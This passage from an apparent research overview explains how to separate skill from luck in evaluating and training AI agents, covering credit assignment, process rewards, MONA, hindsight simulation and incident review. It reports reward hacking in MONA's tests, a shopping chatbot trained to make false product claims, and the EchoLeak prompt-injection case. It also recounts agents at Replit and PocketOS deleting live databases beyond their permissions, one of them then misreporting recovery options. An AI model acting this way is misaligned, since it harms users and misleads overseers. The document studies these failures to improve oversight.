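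## Measuring how much of a result was luck

Outcome training leaves luck in every score and relies on many runs to average it out. Researchers have also found ways to estimate how much of a result was luck and subtract it. This can speed up training and lets them compare two agents with far fewer runs.

### Starting value, skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with two people who buy lottery tickets, only one of whom wins. Both choices of numbers were worth the same on average, so the winner's choice deserves no credit for the prize. To separate choice from chance in longer tasks, they use four quantities:

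- V(s), the value of a situation s, is the average total reward from there on if the agent behaves as usual.
- Q(s, a) is the average total reward if the agent first takes action a and then behaves as usual.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action over the agent's usual behaviour.
- B(s, a, s′) is the luck term. It is the value of the situation s′ that actually followed, minus the average value of all the situations that could have followed.

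Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as a second player, "nature", that picks what happens after each of the agent's actions. B is then nature's advantage. Leaving out the discount that they apply to later rewards, the total reward from a run is:

total reward = V(start) + sum of A + sum of B

Suppose the database agent makes a backup half the time. Its starting value is 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 90 = 69.5. Skipping the backup has an advantage of 49 − 69.5 = −20.5. The database then either survives, which is worth 100, or is lost, which is worth −5,000. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 49.

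| Run | Starting value | Skill | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up | 69.5 | +20.5 | 0 | 90 |
| Skips, database survives | 69.5 | −20.5 | +51 | 100 |
| Skips, database destroyed | 69.5 | −20.5 | −5,049 | −5,000 |

Skipping gets the same skill score whether or not the database survives, as the ex ante standard requires. The luck term is the entire difference between the decision's average value and its actual result. It averages zero over many runs because the good and bad luck cancel out (0.99 × 51 = 0.01 × 5,049).

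The skill score depends on what the agent usually does. An agent that never makes backups scores 0 for skipping one, while an agent that almost always makes them scores nearly −41. To judge whether the decision was good, a reviewer should compare it with the best available option, which gives −41 for both agents.

In longer runs, luck can enter at several points. For example, the earlier log file might show that the migration tool fails once in 100 runs instead of once in 1,000. Suppose the agent reads the file half the time, and makes a backup only if it finds the higher rate. Its starting value is 93.38. Reading the file adds 0.77 for skill. If the file shows the higher rate, bad luck subtracts 4.25, because the agent has to make a backup. The total is then 89.90, which is the 90 units from a migration with a backup minus 0.1 units for reading the file.

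These sums use known probabilities, but Pan and Schölkopf's method has to learn V, A and B from recorded runs, by searching for values that make the equation add up. It also requires the luck term to average zero over everything that could have happened, so it needs a model of how likely each event is. They tested it on five simplified Atari games. Including the luck term in training improved the agents' performance in the games with chance events and made no difference in the others.

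### Comparing a result with what would have happened otherwise

An earlier method removes luck by using information that became available only after the decision. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is very good. Ordinary training on the outcome would make all of Alice's mistakes more likely. If the training program adjusts for Megan's skill, the predicted chance of winning is already high, so Alice gets almost no credit for the win.

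The same idea works for the power cut that hits one migration in 100 and lowers the reward by 200 units. An agent that makes a backup and then suffers a power cut earns −110. The average reward during a power cut is −130.5, so the backup is 20.5 units better than usual for those conditions. Compared with the overall average of 67.5, it would appear to be 177.5 units worse than usual.

Mesnard and colleagues proved that this kind of correction doesn't bias training if the later information is independent of the agent's action, given what the agent knew. A power cut meets this condition, but losing the database does not, because only an agent that skipped the backup can lose it. If the training program compared each run with other runs that ended the same way, runs that lost the database would score 0, since they all earned −5,000. Among runs in which the database survived, those that skipped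 the backup would score about +5 and those that made one about −5, so the agent would learn to skip backups.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) simulate a run again with some of the agent's actions replaced by ones that a baseline policy might have chosen. Wherever the new run matches the original, they keep the same chance events. They then divide the credit among the actions using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each member of a team the average amount they add to the result.

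In their skill-and-luck test, an agent takes 100 steps, and its first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines whether it earns a reward. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines this, whatever the agent does. A good method should therefore credit the last action only on the skill branch.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ten others, using 50 training runs for each. Without added noise, several of these did as well or better. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times the largest reward, their method beat all ten. It used twice as many simulated steps per episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In another test, where the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, the method needed fewer episodes but not less simulation overall.

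Credit again depends on what the agent's actions are compared with. In a small maze, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Almost every step earned similar credit when compared with random actions, but the steps after the door earned almost none when compared with a policy that could already find its way to the goal.

For a single migration, with the agent's own policy as the baseline, this method would give a skipped backup +5 if the database survived and −2,545 if it did not. The average is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 2,545 = −20.5, which equals the advantage. The training signal is therefore correct on average, but the credit for any one run still depends on how it ended.

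### Removing the luck of the cards

Luck also makes it hard to tell which of two agents is better. In one poker match, the program Claudico lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a standard compulsory bet). Professionals consider this a huge margin, but even after 80,000 hands it was only on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016, *AIVAT*).

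The AIVAT method corrects the result of each poker hand for luck. For every card dealt, it takes the average estimated value of all the cards that could have come, subtracts the estimated value of the one that did, and adds the difference to the player's result. A lucky card therefore lowers the score, and an unlucky one raises it. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, AIVAT also corrects for that player's random choices, such as whether to bluff, and averages over the private cards the player could have held.

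For the agent that makes a backup half the time, AIVAT would score every run 69.5, because it treats the agent's random choice as luck too. The score is useful for rating a policy, but it doesn't show whether a particular decision was good.

In no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the results by about 68%, so evaluators needed about a tenth as many hands. A later version of the paper *AIVAT* by Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) reports an 85% reduction in a match between people and a machine, which cut the number of games needed by a factor of 44. The technique also made possible the first statistically significant AI victory over professionals in this form of poker.

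The correction can change the apparent winner. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) discusses Pluribus, a poker program that played 10,000 hands against professionals. Measured by chips, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, its estimated result was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Most of the reduction in standard error came from knowing Pluribus's strategy. An older method that corrected only for the cards reduced the standard error from 88 to 85.

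### Wrong values and wrong odds

AIVAT's average is correct even if its estimates of value are poor, as long as it uses the right probabilities. The table shows the same kind of correction for migrations without a backup, where the true risk is 1 in 100.

| What the estimator assumes | Score if the database survives | Score if it is destroyed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct loss and risk | 49 | 49 | 49 |
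| A loss of 2,500 instead of 5,000 | 74 | −2,426 | 49 |
| A risk of 1 in 1,000 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 |

Using the wrong loss makes the scores noisier, but their average is still right. If the risk is wrong, every migration gets the same wrong score, which makes skipping the backup seem better than making one. The scores also look very precise because they don't vary.

Anyone can work out the odds of drawing a particular card, but it takes data to estimate the failure rate of a migration tool or the error rate of the guns in Gotovina's case.

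The evaluator also has to choose the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm showed why by fitting value estimates to hands that Pluribus and its opponents had already played. With one set of estimates, all 14 players appeared to win by enormous margins, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other sets, they could make any player appear to have won or lost. Someone reviewing a failed migration could likewise excuse or condemn almost any decision by choosing the odds afterwards.

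### Running the same task many times

Repeated runs average out luck without anyone having to specify the odds. They still depend on a model of chance, because the test environment has to produce failures about as often as the real world does.

Agents often get different results on identical tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they looked at. The variation remained even at a temperature of zero (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words).

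*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers ambiguous instructions and differences in the agent's plans as two other possible sources of variation. Results may also vary much more on some tasks than on others. *AgentLens* (2026) describes running one agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

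A rule of thumb for comparing two agents is that each needs about 16 × (s ÷ d)² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level. If s is 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs of the whole benchmark to detect a 2-point difference and about 36 to detect a 1-point difference, in line with Bjarnason and colleagues' figures.

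Comparing agents on a single task can require dozens of runs of each. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents using open-weight models improve a program that predicts flight delays, and analysed 584 runs. In the main experiment, they ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Runs of the same combination typically varied more than the six averages did. Given the differences they observed between agents, a comparison based on three runs of each would have put the weaker agent ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

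Ten of the 312 runs in that experiment broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Anyone who kept only the top-scoring run would have kept one that broke the rules. With such runs excluded, keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program, even though three attempts were too few to show which agent was better.

A confidence interval shows how much risk is still consistent with a clean record. If an agent completes 100 migrations without a backup and loses no databases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of a loss per migration is still about 3%. It would take about 1,530 migrations without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the break-even point of 1 in 510.

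### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report how often an agent succeeds on a single try. Two other scores use repeated tries: pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues give these figures for two agents built on open-weight models:

| Model | One try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
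|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If every problem had been equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them in all five attempts. The actual figure is much higher because the agent solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that changes live data, because the agent may get only one attempt and its owner may need it to succeed every day. Neither score measures how bad the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic.

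In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that never makes backups but succeeds in 99% of migrations would score 0.96.

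Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. If destroying a database counts as a serious violation, the agent that never makes backups scores 0.99. This score still understates rare disasters because the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, so an evaluator should also look at the size of the loss.

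### Estimators that see hidden facts

An estimate of skill can also reintroduce hindsight if the estimator uses information the agent could not have had. Developers sometimes allow this during training. Mesnard and colleagues mention systems that learn from camera images but whose value estimator receives the full state of the simulator, and a StarCraft II program whose estimator also received what the opponent could see.

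Suppose a hidden fault is present in one migration out of 100 and always destroys a database that has no backup. The agent cannot detect the fault, but the estimator can. For an agent that makes a backup half the time, the estimated advantages are:

| Hidden fault | How often | Skipping the backup | Making the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 99% | +5 | −5 |
| Present | 1% | −2,545 | +2,545 |
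| Average | – | −20.5 | +20.5 |

The averages are correct because the agent's choice does not affect whether the fault is there, so the estimator is safe to use in training, given enough runs. But a reviewer who used it to judge single decisions would mark the careful choice down 99 times out of 100.

Checks for problems would be misjudged in the same way. In the log file example, an estimator that already knew the tool's true failure rate would give the agent −0.05 for reading the file when the rate was 1 in 1,000, and +16.35 when it was 1 in 100. Reading the file would therefore look like a waste of time in 95% of runs, even though it is worth doing on average.

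If a reviewer's only estimator uses facts hidden from the agent, the reviewer can still apply the ex ante standard by averaging the estimator's scores over the possible hidden facts, weighting each by how likely it was given what the agent could have known. In this example, the average score for skipping the backup is −20.5, whether or not the fault was there.

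## Rewarding a decision before its result is known

The methods for measuring luck start from a finished run. A developer can also score a decision before its result is known, which keeps luck out of the reward but requires someone to judge the decision itself. Process rewards and foresight approval usually rely on such a judge. Proper scoring rules use the result, but a forecaster gets the best average score under them by reporting its honest probabilities.

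### Rewarding each step

Suppose the database agent gets a process reward of 20 extra units whenever it makes a backup before a migration. A backup then always earns 110 units, and skipping it never earns more than 100, so the agent can learn to make backups without ever losing a database. But it would also make a backup when the log file shows a risk of only 1 in 1,000, even though skipping it is the better decision at that risk. The agent learns the designer's view of which steps are right, including any mistakes in it.

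*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that step-by-step feedback can also correct an agent that makes a mistake halfway but still reaches the right answer. Most of the evidence on this comes from mathematics, where each line of a solution counts as a step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of reward on school math problems. A model trained only on final answers got 16.6% of the problems wrong, not much more than the 14.8% for a model that had also learned from human-written solutions. But the first model's reasoning contained at least one mistake in 12.4% of the problems it got right, compared with 4.4% for the second. The last two figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

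Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. When it picked the best of 100 attempts at each recent exam question, 72.9% of its picks were correct, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result shows only that training on step labels made the reward model better at picking correct solutions.

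A judge that evaluates decisions well can still work poorly as a reward, because training reinforces whatever the judge overrates. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition problems using only the scores from process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. About 43% of the gain in score came from style, and they concluded that these reward models work as "fluency detectors". In one experiment in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that its reward model rated highly.

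*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training data. Even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before the first serious error, so the training data has few bad steps and the reward model tends to score steps too highly. DeepSeek gave up on process reward models early in its work on the model R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step and hard to judge whether one was correct. They also thought reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, was inevitable.

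Having a program check the steps avoids only some of this. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on school problems and rewarded it for calculations that matched those in a reference solution.

| Reward | Correct answers | Sound reasoning, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 18 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% | 27 |

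The steps-only reward gave the most correct answers but the least sound reasoning. The model padded its solutions and often contradicted itself, even though the reward penalised solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. Palandye and colleagues' measurements conflict with their abstract, which describes the steps-only reasoning as more valid. With only 45 questions, the gap between 10 and 18 could partly be chance.

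Outcome rewards have the opposite weakness, because they reward flawed reasoning when it reaches a correct answer. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20% to 40% of correct answers from several tested models rested on flawed reasoning. Rewarding those answers helped early in training, when the model had few other ways to reach a correct answer, but limited its improvement later. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes scoring the whole solution against a list of criteria, which cut unjustified leaps to the answer from 175 to 50. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), ranking correct answers by the quality of their reasoning worked better than either an outcome reward or a process reward model.

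The strongest result also came from judging whole solutions. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to grade proofs without seeing a reference solution, and used its grades to train another model to write proofs. At first the grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it invented the flaws it described, so they trained a third model to check whether the flaws were real. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

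By 2026 DeepSeek was again rewarding reasoning, but with a judge that another model checked. Proofs are well suited to this method because they involve no luck. If every step is right, so is the conclusion. But a migration can fail after a series of sensible steps, and judging whether a step was sensible requires knowing the odds.

Process rewards appeal for agents mainly because they speed up learning. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes runs of up to 50 steps that ended in a single reward of +1 or −1, too little information to teach the agent to use difficult tools. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that penalising harmful steps inside successful runs improved agents' results, though a larger model gained less.

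Some process rewards are averages of outcomes. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that many of them estimate the chance of success from a given point, which can mean running the task many times from there. For the database agent, this would give the earlier values of 49 for skipping the backup and 90 for making it. Such a reward removes the effect of luck but, like an outcome reward, does not reflect dangers absent from training.

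### Approval that ignores what happens next

With foresight approval, an overseer scores each action by how useful it is likely to be, and later results do not change the score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a version of this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning lies in what the agent's choice of action gets credit for:

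- Ordinary training: the reward now + all later rewards
- MONA: the reward now + the overseer's approval

An overseer who knew that the risk was 1 in 100 could give the database agent 49 for skipping the backup and 90 for making it. The agent would then learn to make the backup, whether or not the database survived in any given run. But if the overseer wrongly believed the risk was 1 in 1,000, skipping would score 94.9, and the agent would learn to skip the backup no matter how many databases were lost.

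Farquhar and colleagues were less concerned with luck than with reward hacking that takes several steps. An agent that gets credit for later rewards has a reason to interfere early on with whatever will produce them. They tested this in three simple settings:

- **Coding.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning more if the program passed its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass.
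- **Loans.** A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and a monitor did not notice.
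- **Camera.** An agent on a small grid had to push one block into a hole, after which a camera ended the game. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one block and score twice.

MONA prevented the hack in all three tests. In the coding test, the agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, as judged by tests it had not written. In the loan test, its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality, while the ordinary agent did better than that by cheating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original data for a neural network in the camera test. The network hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA, which led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

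In these settings, nearly all the reward MONA gave up was reward the designers did not want the agent to earn. Farquhar and colleagues expect that in other settings MONA will also give up reward the designers do want. When the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first.

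MONA also does not address hacks that take a single step. In the coding test, an agent could still write a program that looked up the expected answers. The agent also still has a reason to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judge's approval with the result of a second, frozen model's loan decision. The agent then learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model picked up the hint. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. They think the safest method is for overseers to predict how they themselves would finish the task. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier, and actually carrying it out amounts to ordinary training.

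A real overseer will be less reliable than the ideal one in the camera test. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a model trained on examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. None of the agents returned to heavy hacking, but the best run produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agents had probably not trained for long enough. An agent that rarely completes its task has had little opportunity to cheat, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

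### Why honest forecasts score best

A developer can also ask a model for a probability and score it once the result is known. The usual penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

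The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecast can change it. The other term is zero only when q = p, so an honest forecast has the lowest average penalty. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Some sensible-looking penalties lack it. The table compares the Brier score with the plain gap between forecast and result when the true chance of rain is 60%.

| Forecast | Average Brier penalty | Average plain gap |
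|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A forecaster scored by the plain gap between its forecast and the result does best by claiming to be certain. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one should likewise make a model overconfident. For systems that see only the result of the option they chose, it proposes correcting this by subtracting the probability the model gave that option from the reward. On average, this pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score, but half as strongly.

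The Brier score uses outcomes to apply the ex ante standard. One forecast can score badly through bad luck, but over many forecasts, stating the true probabilities gives the best average score. For rare disasters, it can take a large number of forecasts to show which forecaster is better. Suppose a migration without a backup has a 1 in 100 chance of losing the database, and one forecaster states this correctly while another says 1 in 1,000. Their average penalties differ by only 0.009² = 0.000081. It would take about 2,000 such migrations for that gap to reach two standard errors, although the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions about whether to make a backup.

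The forecaster must also have no influence on the event. The chance term is zero when the result is certain, so an agent that forecast the results of its own database migrations could get a perfect score by predicting data loss and then destroying the database.

Several groups have trained language models this way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward. One version of the training penalized a missing answer by 0.25, the same as an answer of 50%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a model of this size matched the accuracy of larger frontier models, and that its probabilities were closer than theirs to how often the events happened.

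*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement from training on outcomes at 5% to 10% of the Brier score. It also warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% if training goes on too long. This probably happens, even though the score rewards honesty, because each training question has only one recorded result. A model that sees the same questions repeatedly can memorise the results, and a forecast of 0% or 100% then scores best on those questions. The 2026 survey mentions a related danger, that rewarding a single result can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened.

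*FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on questions that were still open when the model answered them, so there was no result to memorise. Over eight days of training, accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved.

Developers also want correct answers, not only honest odds. When a model has to name an answer as well as its confidence, the Brier score gives it little incentive to try hard questions, because a low-confidence answer barely changes the score whether it is right or wrong. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), adding a reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" replies to about 4% and improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score.

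### Showing the evaluator a simulated result

Foresight approval depends on what the evaluator expects to happen, and an agent may be able to raise those expectations just by sounding optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose the opposite approach in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), where evaluators see the likely consequences of the agent's advice before they rate it.

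The main test used a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature got −1. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. It learned to claim, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. In simulated tests of one model, its ratings rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' utility fell to −0.71. They trained another version on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a language model's simulation of what the customer bought and whether it met the requirement. Its ratings reached only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

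They then tried both kinds of chatbot, built on a newer model, with 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was misleading them. This is a serious problem for any method that judges a plan by how it looks in advance.

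The evidence is limited because a language model, not people, supplied the ratings used in training, and the study with people covered only ten shopping scenarios. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. But the simulator did not have to be very good, since utility still reached 0.12 when they used the chatbot's own small model to simulate the results.

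### Whether a simulated future counts as hindsight

Despite its name, hindsight simulation can judge a decision by its expected value, which is an ex ante standard. It does so if the simulator uses only the information available at the time and the evaluator averages over many simulated futures with the right probabilities.

The shopping test largely meets the condition about information. The evaluator learned something from the simulated results that the customer had not known, but the chatbot had the list of features, so it was fair to mark it down for recommending the wrong television. If a simulator included a fault that nobody could have detected, the evaluator would be judging the chatbot with real hindsight.

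The averaging is harder to get right. Liang and colleagues had their evaluator compare two interactions and pick the better one. Suppose an evaluator compares migrations this way, seeing one simulated result for each option. It would pick skipping the backup 99 times out of 100, and its choices would not record how large the loss is in the remaining case. An agent trained on these choices would probably learn to skip the backup. If the evaluator instead saw each option's average over many simulated migrations, it would compare 49 for skipping the backup with 90 for making one, and it would pick the backup every time.

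Even a correct average does not answer the objection that Farquhar and colleagues raise to RLHS. They argue that feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones, can teach an agent to hack its reward over several steps. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they would rely on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking an agent's work.

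The two experiments differ in what the agent could influence. The shopping chatbot could not change whether a television had 8K resolution by describing it differently, so a simulation exposed its false claims. In the loan test, the frozen model based its decision on the agent's summary, and the agent learned to influence that decision. Simulated results therefore seem safest when they depend on facts the agent cannot alter. A simulated migration would meet this condition if the developer set the tool's failure rate, but not if the simulator took it from the agent's own report.

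### Judges who prefer fluent advice

An evaluator who judges by appearances may also approve of bad advice that is well written. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, tested this on records of 800 Open University students. The task was to decide, partway through a course, which students needed help such as a call from a tutor. On day 56, Atkinson's reference rule called for action for 30% of the students, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recommended it for 73%. At a university with 10,000 students, that difference would mean about 4,300 unnecessary contacts each time.

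A language model that graded the advice gave higher marks to a confident explanation of why a student needed a call than to a correct but terse recommendation to do nothing. Using its grades as a reward would therefore have encouraged more unnecessary calls. Instructing GPT-4o to avoid excessive intervention made it intervene too rarely.

Atkinson's rule used the students' final results, which nobody knew on day 56, so some of the "unnecessary" calls may have been sensible precautions. But simple models trained on the early records could reproduce most of the rule's choices, which suggests that much of the relevant information was available by then. Atkinson also designed the system that did best in the comparison. Nobody made the calls, so the study cannot show how much harm they would have done. The study is better evidence about the grader, which rewarded good prose without checking whether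 the student needed help.

A developer can use results to test the overseer without using them to reward the agent. The overseer could forecast the chance that each migration will fail, and the developer could later calculate the Brier score of those forecasts. An overseer who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 would score poorly if databases were lost, but the agent's reward for each migration would stay the same. Scoring forecasts would not catch every problem. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in a prediction market might spot the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward for the agent. An overseer who relied on those accurate forecasts would approve the cheating.

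## Reviewing incidents caused by AI agents

The reviewer of an incident starts with the result and must work back to the decision, whereas a developer can score a decision before its result is known. The reviewer could do this in six steps. Each step has a counterpart in another field, but most are still proposals for AI agents.

| Step | Existing practice | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix what the agent had seen | Flight recorders, server logs | Partly established, but developers keep logs for different periods |
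| 2. Establish what it could have checked | Accident inquiries, negligence cases | Common in write-ups, with no standard method |
| 3. Rerun it many times from the same point | Engineers reproducing a software fault | Established in testing, a proposal for incidents |
| 4. Compare it with a reference agent or a competent person | Substitution test in aviation, reference drivers | Proposal |
| 5. Have reviewers rate the decision without knowing the result | Experiments on bias | Proposal |
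| 6. Divide responsibility among agent, operator and developer | Classification of causes in aviation | Proposal, with some published frameworks |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest published framework. It covers what to record, how to sort the causes and what investigators need to reconstruct an incident, but not blind ratings or a reference agent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations still define, monitor and report AI incidents inconsistently.

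### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him, incorrectly, that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself.

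The second case concerns PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates it to 24 April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between two credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. To do so it needed an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found one in an unrelated file and, with a single command, deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

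The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

A reviewer who judged by results would have changed the verdict within days, even though the agent's decision to delete the volume was the same. On Saturday the agent appeared to have destroyed three months of bookings, but soon afterwards the damage turned out to be a long outage and a lot of manual work.

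### What the agent had seen and could have checked

The record should contain the exact text the model received, which may differ from what the user typed. If the software around Replit's model had summarised a long session, for example, the summary could have left out the freeze. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store every input and output of both the model and the surrounding software by default. They also recommend keeping the model version, the state of each tool before and after use, and any errors.

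Developers often delete records of an agent's inputs and outputs. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic normally kept them for 30 days, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If a fault is discovered six weeks later, a reviewer may have only the damage as evidence.

The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why reviewers need logs. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had misclassified the hidden instructions as the user's or had classified them correctly and followed them anyway. These two faults would probably need different fixes.

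For the PocketOS agent, the relevant facts were in several places:

| Fact | Where it was | Could the agent have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| It should not run destructive commands unasked | Its instructions | It already had this |
| The volume held live data | Railway's systems | Probably, by looking up the volume |
| Wiping a volume deletes its backups | Railway's documentation | Yes, by reading it |
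| Nobody wanted the volume deleted | The founder's head | Yes, by asking |
| Railway kept separate disaster backups | Inside Railway | Probably not, since the founder had no clear answer after 30 hours |

The instruction in the top row is a little weaker than it looks, because the wording the agent later quoted forbids destructive *git* commands. Git tracks changes to code and doesn't manage storage, so an agent could delete a volume without breaking the rule as written, though a competent engineer would have understood the rule's purpose.

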